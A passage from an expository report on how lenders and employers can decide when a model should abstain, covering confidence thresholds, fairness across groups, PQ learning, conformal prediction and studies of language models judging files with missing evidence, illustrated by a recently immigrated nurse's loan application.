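A lender that doesn't trust its model's probabilities can choose a threshold by counting errors instead. It needs held-out data, meaning past cases with known outcomes that it did not use to fit the model. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure. The lender uses half of the held-out cases to list candidate thresholds, then tests them on the other half, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, it counts the answers and errors and calculates an upper bound on the selective risk. It stops at the first threshold whose bound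 is not below the target and uses the last one that passed.

The bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for luck in a limited sample. If the model is wrong about 45 of 900 held-out cases, the observed error rate is 5 percent, but the lender can be 90 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 6.1 percent. A low error rate is much harder to certify with a small sample. Even if the model makes no errors, the lender needs at least 45 answered cases to certify a rate below 5 percent at the same confidence.

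This guarantee requires new applicants to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that both sets come from the same population and shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Every borrower in the lender's held-out data has at least two years of domestic credit history, so the guarantee does not cover the nurse, however many such cases the lender adds. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen distribution shifts.

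Researchers tested two language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, that chose answers from fixed lists, such as a bank customer's possible requests. They set thresholds for a 10 percent error rate on familiar tasks plus two practice shifts, then tested each model on nine other shifted datasets, with three training runs each. With a threshold on the probability of the top answer, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 of its 27 tests, and its error rate averaged 16 percent. The larger model exceeded the target in 5 of 27.

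Saeed and colleagues got better results from a score trained to predict errors, which also used the margin between the top two options and the number of options. With it, one model exceeded the target in 5 tests and the other in 3. On some datasets, though, no threshold would have helped much. When the smaller model sorted bank customers' requests or financial news, even the most confident 5 percent of its answers were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time.

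### An average that hides the errors

Suppose 20 of the lender's 1,000 applicants are unfamiliar, and the model answers 15 of them and gets 6 wrong. The selective risk is 40 percent for these applicants and 4.4 percent for everyone else (39 errors in 885 answers), while the overall figure is still 5 percent.

In this example, the threshold makes the model abstain on a quarter of the unfamiliar people, compared with about a tenth of the other applicants. That is still far too few abstentions to make its remaining answers about unfamiliar people reliable. As with overall calibration, the group is so small that it barely affects the average.

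The lender can calculate the error rate for unfamiliar people separately if it knows who they are and how their loans turned out. With 15 answers, the estimate is very imprecise, since six errors give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 68 percent. Even if the model had made no errors about these 15 people, the lender could say with 90 percent confidence only that the error rate was below about 14 percent.

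### When a higher threshold makes things worse

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that raising the threshold can fail to protect the worst-served group and sometimes makes things worse for that group. They used five datasets in which some feature usually, but not always, goes with the right answer. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs from a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, including some who have not been diagnosed or treated.

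The researchers divided each dataset into groups by correct answer and misleading feature, and tracked each group's accuracy as the threshold rose. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100 to 50 percent raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77 to 95 percent, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

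On CelebA, where the model judged hair color from photos, the worst group's accuracy started below 50 percent and fell as the threshold rose. According to the researchers' blog post for the Stanford AI Lab, the worst group's accuracy on the other three datasets sometimes fell, and never rose by more than 10 points until coverage was so low that the estimates became noisy.

The explanation uses the margin, M, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. At threshold τ the model abstains on everyone whose margin is between −τ and τ, so its accuracy on the rest is:

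A(τ) = P(M ≥ τ) / [ P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ) ]

A threshold's effect on a group therefore depends on the group's ratio of confident errors to confident correct answers. The table shows this for three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstaining | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
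| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The model answers a smaller share of the second and third groups and still helps them less. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including bell curves, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50 percent or more and lowers it otherwise. If the distribution is lopsided, as it was for the worst groups in the X-ray dataset and a dataset of bird photos, accuracy may not rise even if it starts above 50 percent.

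They also compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold but spread them over the groups at random. The real models did substantially worse than the imaginary ones on the worst group.

The groups in these experiments were present in the training data, so the results may understate the problem for people who were absent from it. A lender's model can be less than 50 percent accurate for one group even if most borrowers repay. For example, it might treat a short credit history as a strong sign of default and recommend rejecting most recent immigrants, when most of them would have repaid. A higher threshold could remove the low-confidence rejections and leave the high-confidence ones, which would probably go to the people with the shortest histories.

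### Remedies for uneven accuracy

Jones and colleagues' main remedy is to make the model about equally accurate for every group before adding a threshold. They used group DRO, a training method that minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimize over θ: max_g E[ loss(θ; X, Y) | group g ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. With models trained this way, raising the threshold consistently improved the worst group's accuracy, at close to the rate of the random comparison. The method needs a group label for every training example and examples from every group, so it could help a lender with a few hundred loans to recent immigrants, but not a lender with none.

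Abstaining can make a system more fair or less fair, and later work has tried to build fairness into the abstention rule. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), Schreuder and Chzhen showed in 2021 that a classifier cannot always satisfy certain fairness criteria if it has to answer every case. In 2024, Yin and colleagues designed algorithms that balance abstention across groups.

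The 2026 paper argues that most of this work checks only a few broad groups, and that abstaining when confidence is low disproportionately affects small groups. Its method requires answers about a small subgroup to be consistent with the broader groups it belongs to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. A lender using it might judge the nurse partly by how other salaried hospital staff repaid their loans. The lender would no longer abstain on people merely because they are rare, but it would make mistakes if recent immigrants differ from their colleagues in ways that affect repayment.

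Sargeant and colleagues point out that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so a rule that abstains on uncertain cases will abstain more often for these groups. In the example above, the lender could cut the error rate for unfamiliar applicants by abstaining on nearly all 20 of them, but then almost none of them would get an answer. If the lender instead equalized abstention rates across groups, unfamiliar applicants would face more errors. Which option is better depends on what happens to people after the model abstains.

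### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines how much better a threshold could work by comparing real models with an ideal one that makes the same predictions but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Suppose the lender's model would be correct on 920 of its 1,000 applicants if it answered them all. The ideal version could answer those 920 without error. At 90 percent coverage, it would be 100 percent accurate, while the lender's model is 95 percent accurate, a gap of 5 percentage points.

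If a is the model's accuracy with no abstaining, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c otherwise. The selective-classification gap, Δ(c), is this ideal minus the model's actual accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot bound the measured gap by a sum of five terms:

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

The first term comes from chance in the outcomes, such as a borrower unexpectedly losing a job. The second arises when a model is too simple, like the hospital model that fits a straight line to age. The third, ranking error (ε_rank), is the accuracy lost because the confidence score puts people in the wrong order. The fourth reflects the limited size of the test sample, and the last covers imperfect training and distribution shift. A single change can affect several terms at once, so the formula works better as a checklist than as an exact breakdown of the error.

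Chance can matter a lot. When the researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter language model on multiple-choice questions, the average gap over all coverage levels was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter.

The ranking term explains why recalibration does less than a lender might expect. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two possible outcomes, this changes the confidence levels but still ranks the predictions in the same order, so at 90 percent coverage the model makes predictions for the same 900 people, with the same 45 errors. Recalibration still matters for Chow's rule, which compares p with a fixed number.

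In Rabanser and Papernot's image tests, temperature scaling made confidence scores more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, though networks trained only on established borrowers could still all give the same wrong answer about the nurse.

A lender can check for ranking error by training a second model to predict when the first is wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. Like the other checks, this works only for people whose outcomes the lender knows.

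Rabanser and Papernot studied distribution shift using artificially corrupted photos and a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. Shift widened the gap, and more severe corruption widened it further. Abstaining no longer left the model with mostly easy cases, because it was often confident and wrong. They recommend combining a threshold with a way to detect shift, or with a score that ranks people better under shift.

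An institution could also abstain strategically on people it would rather not serve. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high. The proposed defense includes a calibration audit. If a model reports 60 percent confidence for a group but is right about 95 percent of its members, the low confidence needs explaining.

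### Combining distance with confidence

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive a better ranking from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Their ideal score is a likelihood ratio:

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

p_c(x) measures how common records like x are among the cases the model gets right, and p_w(x) how common they are among those it gets wrong. By the lemma, a threshold on the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) lets through the fewest wrong predictions of any rule that abstains on the same share of correct ones.

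Nobody knows these two densities exactly, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from distances. One version is:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ [ log v_i(x) − log u_i(x) ], summed over i = 1 to k

where u_i(x) is the distance to the i-th nearest training case that the model got right, and v_i(x) the distance to the i-th nearest that it got wrong. A borrower at a distance of 1 from the former and 4 from the latter scores log 4, or about 1.39. An applicant at a distance of 10 from both scores zero, so a lender would abstain on her first. Someone surrounded equally closely by the model's successes and its mistakes also scores zero, so the score cannot separate unfamiliar people from unpredictable ones.

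The final step adds a multiple of the model's confidence to the distance score. Heng and Soh tested this with an image classifier on a standard set of photos and six shifted versions, including sketches and other renditions. Averaged over all coverage levels, the error rate was 8.4 percent when they ranked images by top probability, 5.9 percent with the new distance score and 5.6 percent with both. When they replaced the top probability with the difference between the two highest raw outputs, the combined score's error rate fell to 5.0 percent. For a yes-or-no loan decision, the two confidence measures rank applicants identically on their own, but they can produce different rankings once a distance score is added.

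The gain on text was much smaller. On product reviews that included a shift, the best combination reduced the average error rate from 13.9 to 13.6 percent. Heng and Soh did not test tables of personal records. They also assumed that the shift changes what the inputs look like but not the set of possible answers.

Ordinary distance from the training data does not seem to be enough for deciding when to abstain. In the image tests, ranking by nearest-neighbor distance gave an average error rate of 9.8 percent, worse than ranking by the top probability. Saeed and colleagues also found that adding distance to their learned score led to more missed targets. Across three target error rates, misses rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one, out of 81 tests each. In their explanation, being far from the familiar data meant a wrong answer under some shifts but not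 others.

Heng and Soh's score avoids some of this by comparing a new case with the model's past successes and mistakes. But for the nurse, all of those successes and mistakes come from established borrowers. If her nearest neighbors are young borrowers whom the model predicted correctly, she could get a high score and still get an unreliable answer.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a model can make few errors on any new population, however different, if it is allowed to abstain. In their framework, PQ learning, P is the familiar distribution and Q the new one. The learner receives cases from P with their outcomes and cases from Q without them. It must then satisfy the following condition with high probability, for a chosen small number ε:

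P(abstain on a familiar person) + P(answer a new person wrongly) ≤ ε

A lender could take the unlabeled cases from applications by recent immigrants, even if it had never lent to any of them. The method needs these cases because every model makes some mistakes, and a new population might consist largely of people who resemble a case the model gets wrong. Each of them might look ordinary alone, so only their unusual number would reveal the problem.

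Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a model to the familiar cases. It then searches for another model of the same type that agrees with the first on the familiar cases but disagrees on many of the new ones. The algorithm abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more alternatives of this kind. For example, one model might predict that people without a credit file will repay, and another that they will default. Both models can fit the data on established borrowers perfectly, so the algorithm would abstain on the nurse.

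The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all new people, which is weaker than limiting selective risk, the share of wrong answers among the people answered. With ε at 0.05, a model could give answers about only 10 percent of recent immigrants, be wrong about half of those, and still meet the guarantee.

It also permits a great deal of abstaining. Goldwasser and colleagues show that:

P(abstain on a new person) ≤ P(abstain on a familiar person) + TV(P, Q)

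TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the two populations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Every established borrower has a credit file and no one in the nurse's group does, so the distance is 1 and the model may abstain on the whole group.

The main proof also assumes that a fixed rule links records to outcomes, that the rule is the same in both populations, and that the chosen type of model can represent it. Loan repayment depends partly on chance, so no fixed rule can predict it perfectly. If even the best model has an error rate of η in both populations, the guarantee cannot in general be better than √η, up to a constant factor. For an error rate of 4 percent, √η is 20 percent.

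Computing time is another obstacle. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) reports that all earlier PQ algorithms relied on steps that are too slow even for simple linear classifiers. The paper's own algorithms are much faster for several kinds of classifier, including linear ones and small decision trees, but they assume that the training data follow a simple distribution, such as a bell curve or independent coin flips, which loan files do not.

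Goldwasser and colleagues themselves advise against PQ learning where abstaining more often on some groups than others could harm people. Their example is software that classifies gender from photos and does badly on dark-skinned faces, probably because developers trained it on light-skinned ones. They say it is better to collect more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not to use machine learning at all. The same advice seems to apply to lending.

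### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outcomes that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. A lender can answer when the set contains only "repay" or only "default", and abstain when it contains both.

In a simple version, the lender gives each of n held-out cases a surprise score, which is one minus the probability the model gave the true outcome. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the permitted failure rate. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 90th score. For a new applicant, the set includes every outcome whose score would be no higher than this threshold.

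If the new applicant is exchangeable with the held-out ones, their true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being in the set. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, because a poor model simply produces larger sets. (Statisticians call the share of sets that contain the truth "coverage" too, but here the word keeps its earlier meaning.)

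The guarantee does not limit selective risk. Suppose the method returns both outcomes for 600 of 1,000 applicants and a single outcome for the other 400, of which 100 are wrong. The sets contain the truth for 900 applicants, as promised, but a quarter of the single-outcome answers are wrong. In Saeed and colleagues' shifted tests, when the models answered only if the set had one member, the smaller model was wrong 24.5 percent of the time on average and the larger one 12.1 percent, at a nominal error rate of 10 percent. The shift also broke the exchangeability assumption in those tests.

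Like selective risk, a 90 percent average can hide a group for which the sets are usually wrong. The lender can fix this by running the procedure separately for each group, using only that group's held-out outcomes, so that each group gets its own guarantee. This takes at least 9 outcomes per group with α = 0.1, and at least 19 with α = 0.05. With fewer outcomes, the method has to return every possible outcome.

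A well-known impossibility result shows that the groups cannot shrink to one person each unless the lender makes assumptions about the population. Suppose a method produced a set with a guaranteed 90 percent chance of including the true outcome for every individual record, whatever the population. If records contain continuous values such as exact income, almost certainly nobody in the past data has the nurse's exact record. The data would therefore look the same whether people with her record always repaid or always defaulted. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, the set must include "repay" at least 90 percent of the time and "default" at least 90 percent of the time. It must then include both at least 80 percent of the time, so the lender would learn almost nothing from it.

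The lender could still get a guarantee for recent immigrants as a group. At the 95 percent level, it would need at least 19 known repayment outcomes from people like the nurse, and it will have none until it lends to some of them.

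## Recognising thin evidence when the evaluator is a language model

The methods described so far compare a new applicant with past cases. A lender that prompts a general-purpose language model to judge loan files usually can't do this, because it can't see the model's training data. It can still ask whether the nurse's file contains enough evidence to support a judgment. In tests, many language models give a verdict even when the evidence is missing. How often they do this depends heavily on the model and sometimes on the wording of the prompt.

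### Why distance is hard to measure

An OOD score needs a clear definition of what counts as familiar. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that language models learn from such broad collections of web text that the line between familiar and unfamiliar has blurred. Researchers who need text that is definitely unfamiliar to a model may have to train one for the purpose. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, trained a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typos, then tested it on stories with typos.

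Many out-of-distribution scores start from a classifier's probabilities for a fixed list of outcomes. A language model typically has no such list, so researchers have to design separate detectors for it, according to *AP-OOD* (2026).

A lender can create a reference by fine-tuning a language model on its own past files. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that compares the probability of a text under the original model and under the fine-tuned copy:

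o(x) = p_original(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The score is high for text that fine-tuning made relatively unlikely. It is close to the ratio used in Bayes' rule, with the original model standing in for the population of unfamiliar people.

A lender that only writes a prompt has no fine-tuned copy, so it cannot measure distance. Even if it could, a small distance would not mean much, because training text that resembles the nurse's file may not show whether people like her repay. It is more practical to ask whether her file supports the judgment the lender wants.

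### Three findings on each criterion

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) distinguishes three findings that an evaluator can make on each criterion in a job interview. Positive evidence shows that the candidate meets the criterion, and negative evidence explicitly shows bad practice. Evidence is insufficient if the answer shows neither.

Suppose a lender asks its model to judge three criteria: steady income, affordable payments and a record of repaying debts. The nurse's payslips are positive evidence on the first two. Her file contains nothing on the third, so the evidence there is insufficient. If it showed that she had defaulted on two recent loans, the evidence would be negative.

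In the final version of Alsayed's rules, the system rejects a candidate for any negative finding, advances a candidate only if all three findings are positive, and defers every other case. Under these rules the lender would defer the nurse's application. If the model recorded her missing credit file as negative evidence, the lender would refuse her, although it had learned nothing bad about her.

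An average score can hide the same mistake. If the model scores each criterion from 1 to 4 and gives the nurse 4, 4 and 1, her average is 3. A loan officer who sees only the average can't tell whether the 1 stands for a blank or a default.

Missing evidence does sometimes carry information. By Bayes' rule:

odds of repaying, given a blank file = odds before × P(blank | repays) / P(blank | defaults)

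Someone who immigrated eight months ago would probably have a blank credit file whether or not she was going to repay, so the likelihood ratio for the blank file is close to 1. If the rest of her application suggests a 90 percent chance of repayment (odds of 9 to 1), the estimate should stay at about 90 percent. A model that treats blank files as nine times as common among defaulters would cut it to 50 percent. A blank file is harder to explain for an applicant who has lived in the country for thirty years, and could reasonably count for more.

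Recruitment software can count missing evidence against a candidate. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation published in July 2026, tested Talenteria, a platform that lets employers set questions that can disqualify candidates. One question asked which coding languages the candidate knew, and the expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and Javascript. The candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, and received one star out of four and the label "No match". The software's explanation cited the absence of Java and C# and the presence of unlisted languages. The candidate had not said they couldn't use Java or C#, so the evidence on those two languages was insufficient rather than negative. Talenteria replied that such questions are generally meant for strict requirements, such as permission to work in a country.

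### A test with interview answers

Alsayed tested the distinction on 540 synthetic interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote nine answers for each of 60 scenarios. Three were meant to show competence, three to show bad practice and three to leave out the information needed for either judgment. The three answers in each group were meant to express the same content in different styles.

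The study compared four methods:

- Scoring only gives each criterion 1 to 4 points. The candidate advances with an average of at least 3, fails with 1.5 or less, and is otherwise a case to defer.
- Evidence-aware evaluation labels the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient, and bases the verdict on the labels.
- A third method also checks that the quotations supporting each label really appear in the answer.
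- The integrated method, called ESDSA, adds a consistency check. If another AI-assisted step has judged three wordings equivalent, all three must get the same verdict, or the system defers all three.

The table shows results for two rounds of 216 answers each. Deferrals lower coverage, and disagreement is the share of the remaining verdicts that differed from a reference judgment.

| Method | Coverage, held-out round | Disagreement, held-out round | Coverage, earlier round | Disagreement, earlier round |
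|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only | 71.30% | 1.95% (3 of 154) | 66.7% | 6.2% |
| Evidence-aware | 92.59% | 4.50% (9 of 200) | 91.7% | 13.1% |
| With quotation check | 90.28% | 4.10% (8 of 195) | 88.9% | 13.5% |
| Integrated (ESDSA) | 85.19% | 3.80% (7 of 184) | 76.9% | 9.0% |

Labeling the evidence did not make the system more cautious. In the held-out round, the evidence-aware method gave 46 more verdicts than scoring alone, with six more disagreements. The quotation check changed little, because nearly all the quotations were genuine. It also can't show whether a genuine quotation supports the conclusion.

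The consistency check changed 11 more verdicts to "defer" in the held-out round, and 10 of them had agreed with the reference. All 10 came from groups in which two wordings received "advance" and the third "defer", so in each group one deferral removed two verdicts that matched the reference. The check did better in the earlier round, where 11 of the 26 verdicts it removed had disagreed with the reference.

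These comparisons are only as reliable as the AI-assisted reference judgments. The model family that wrote the answers also produced most of the reference labels, and no independent experts checked them. Alsayed acknowledges these limitations and does not claim that the integrated method is better overall.

The held-out round included 72 answers written to lack sufficient evidence. The evidence-aware method gave a verdict on 58 of them, and only seven of those verdicts disagreed with the reference labels. So the reference labels must also have included a verdict for at least 51 of the 72. Perhaps the model failed to write answers that really lacked sufficient evidence, or perhaps the reference labels, like the evaluator's verdicts, were based on too little evidence. Either way, the low disagreement rates are poor evidence that the evaluator can recognize thin evidence.

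### Choosing between resumes

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built resumes whose correct ranking they already knew, so they did not need reference judgments. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to extract the required and preferred qualifications for each job. They generated a base resume with exactly the required qualifications, then created worse candidates by removing one to three of these and better ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications.

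They also made pairs of equally qualified resumes by rewording a resume and adding different signals of race and gender, such as names or awards. The model being tested could choose either resume or abstain.

If one candidate has all the other's relevant qualifications and more, choosing the weaker one is an unjustified selection, and abstaining is an unjustified abstention. Castleman and colleagues report each as a share of a model's errors:

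unjustified selection = weaker candidate chosen / (weaker candidate chosen + abstained)

unjustified abstention = abstained / (weaker candidate chosen + abstained)

The model should always abstain when two candidates are equally qualified. The table shows how often models chose the better candidate when there was one, and how often they picked a candidate when the two were equal. The last column uses real resumes from an online forum, which the researchers edited to control the qualifications.

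| Model | Chose the better candidate, software engineer | Chose between equals, software engineer | Chose between equals, nurse practitioner | Chose between equals, real software resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 82% | 77% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 63% | 39% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 25% | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
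| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 28% | 54% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 2% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 5% | 6% | 18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 10% | 7% | 2% |

Models that were good at spotting the better candidate could still favour one of two equal candidates. Gemma 3 12B chose the better software engineer 96 percent of the time, but it also chose between equal candidates 63 percent of the time. In their justifications, models sometimes wrote that two candidates were equal and then cited a false difference, such as better formatting.

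When one candidate was better, most models erred mainly by abstaining (the median share was 93 percent of errors), but 65 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were unjustified selections. Castleman and colleagues argue that models should lean toward abstaining in high-stakes decisions, because a wrong selection denies a qualified person an opportunity.

Rewording the prompt had small effects on average but large ones for some models. The rate at which Gemma chose between equal software engineers fell from 63 to 11 percent after a person rephrased the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 5 to 28 percent after a language model rephrased it. An employer that changes a few sentences in its prompt could therefore unintentionally change how often the system abstains.

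These numbers are weaker evidence about how models handle thin files than they might seem. Two equally qualified candidates can both be thoroughly documented, so abstaining on a tie is different from abstaining for lack of evidence. In the unequal pairs, a qualification missing from a resume counts as one the person lacks. That is reasonable for a controlled test, but a model could score perfectly and still rank the nurse below every applicant with a longer file.

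### Questions without enough information

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One example is a request for a dog's dose that includes the prescription in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

Their main measure was recall, the share of such questions on which a model abstained. They defined abstaining broadly to include expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. A smaller language model judged the responses, with 88 percent accuracy on a sample that people had labeled.

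No model did well on everything. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a medical dataset called MediQ. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from. These reasoning models often invented the missing information and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

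*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines this gap more closely in five small reasoning models. On unanswerable math problems, the models abstained between 17 and 54 percent of the time, even though the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if information was missing. Some failures were long, circular attempts that reached the length limit. When the researchers interrupted these attempts and demanded an answer, the models said "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the cases. A simple classifier could also usually predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was answerable. The models had information about what was missing, but their final answers often did not reflect it.

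A lender can recover some of this with a better prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing when a model should abstain increased recall without causing much unnecessary abstention. Dedicated training can also help. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning models are not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

Newer models still differ widely. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on SQuAD 2.0, an AbstentionBench dataset of questions about passages that may not contain the answer. The frontier models answered 8.5 to 11.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without special tuning answered 29 to 51 percent. This task is fairly similar to judging a loan file, because the model is given the relevant text and has to detect what is missing.

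The results look worse when the model has to rely on its own knowledge. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place, and both versions were repeated three times.

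| Model | Abstained, correct answer available | Abstained, correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Across all eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. A model's general tendency to abstain mattered much more. But some abstentions when a correct answer was available may have been sensible, because the questions were hard and a model that doesn't know the answer should abstain in both versions. Wilcox and colleagues also generated and checked the questions automatically, without expert review.

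Making a model abstain more often doesn't necessarily make it abstain on the right cases. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models with a few worked examples in the prompt. Adding an example of an unanswerable question led to 272 new abstentions on questions that did have answers. The models' earlier answers to these questions had an average quality score of 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for the questions they still answered. That difference could be due to chance. The example mostly removed reasonably good answers, as ESDSA's consistency check did in the held-out round.

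### Confidence when evidence disappears

If a model's confidence fell whenever its evidence got thinner, a lender could rely on a confidence threshold to catch files like the nurse's. van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested this by deleting growing portions of the passage that GPT-4o-mini needed to answer a question. The model answered each question ten times. If p_k is the share of the ten responses that gave answer k, two measures of uncertainty are:

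confidence: c = max_k p_k

entropy: H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one, and entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. On a subset of 148 questions that depended on the passage, accuracy fell to 5 percent without the passage, but average confidence was still 52 percent. Entropy followed the loss of accuracy more closely than confidence did.

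The contrast is less striking than it looks, because van Buuren chose those 148 questions partly because they had high entropy and much lower accuracy without the passage. For a yes-or-no loan decision, entropy still provides no information beyond confidence. A lender might learn more by asking the model an open question, such as how the nurse handled her previous loans. If ten responses give several different histories, the model is making them up.

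Agreement between a model's repeated answers would not prove that it has enough evidence. For 41 of the 400 questions in van Buuren's full sample, the model gave the same wrong answer almost every time when it had no passage. For example, it said "AFC" stands for Asian Football Confederation, though the missing passage was about American football.

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 300 questions about short clips, first from up to 18 frames and then from 6. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, even though it had less evidence the second time. Ortiz concludes that the available evidence should set an upper limit on confidence.

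Ortiz's other results are more encouraging for thresholds. A threshold that gave an error rate of about 9 percent with the full set of frames gave about the same rate with only 6 frames, because the model abstained more and coverage fell from 63.7 to 53.7 percent. A third of the questions were about who or what was in the video, or similar details that a single frame can often show, so it was sometimes appropriate for the model's confidence to stay the same when it saw fewer frames.

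Telling a model that information may be missing seems to do little by itself. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues added increasingly strong warnings of this kind to 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82 and 84 percent. Its confidence was slightly too low, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident. But the warnings removed nothing from the questions, so a good model had little reason to change its answers. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", and some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence.

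### Identical CVs with different scores

Sometimes a score changes even when the evidence stays the same. Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in January and February 2026. Two staff members each applied to ten identical job listings with the same CV (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026).

On Talenteria, the identical applications for a legal job scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and those for a technical job between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technical applications a 28 percent match. In a second round, Privacy International set Talenteria to reject candidates who scored below 6. Two of the ten identical legal applications did, but the software left them unsorted instead of rejecting them. Scores for scripted answers to Talenteria's AI video interviews also varied, from 4.9 to 6.0 for the legal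 job.

Both platforms gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written using the job description, even though these left out obvious information. One had a placeholder instead of the candidate's degree. Privacy International suggests the software may have been matching keywords. If so, a candidate could make up for missing evidence by repeating the employer's language, while an honest but unusual CV would lose points.

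The investigation used only two people's CVs on free trial accounts, and the results may not apply to current versions. Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that AI scores can vary, but noted that human reviewers can also weigh the same CV differently. It told Privacy International that it had since replaced a GPT-4-generation model with GPT-5 and now lets recruiters override match scores. Manatal did not respond.

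A lender could look for this problem by scoring the nurse's file ten times. If some scores are above the approval threshold and others below it, a decision based on a single score would depend partly on chance. Averaging the ten scores would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't correct the error if the model treats her blank credit file as a bad one every time.

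## Choosing between abstaining, flagging, asking and deferring

When an evaluator's software detects an unfamiliar person or a file with little evidence, the institution's best response depends on how harmful mistakes would be, how well human reviewers perform, and what happens to the person if nobody acts. For the nurse, asking for more evidence is the best option under a fairly wide range of assumptions. Abstaining without sending her file to anyone has the same effect as refusing her.

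### The nurse's case in expected costs

Let p be the chance that the nurse would repay. Suppose a bad loan costs 25, and refusing her when she would have repaid costs 10, counting her loss as well as the lender's. A human review costs 2. Reviewers are wrong 20 percent of the time, or 25 percent when they see a flagged score. Asking for more evidence costs 1 and cuts the error rate to 10 percent, but 15 percent of applicants drop out when asked. All these numbers are illustrative.

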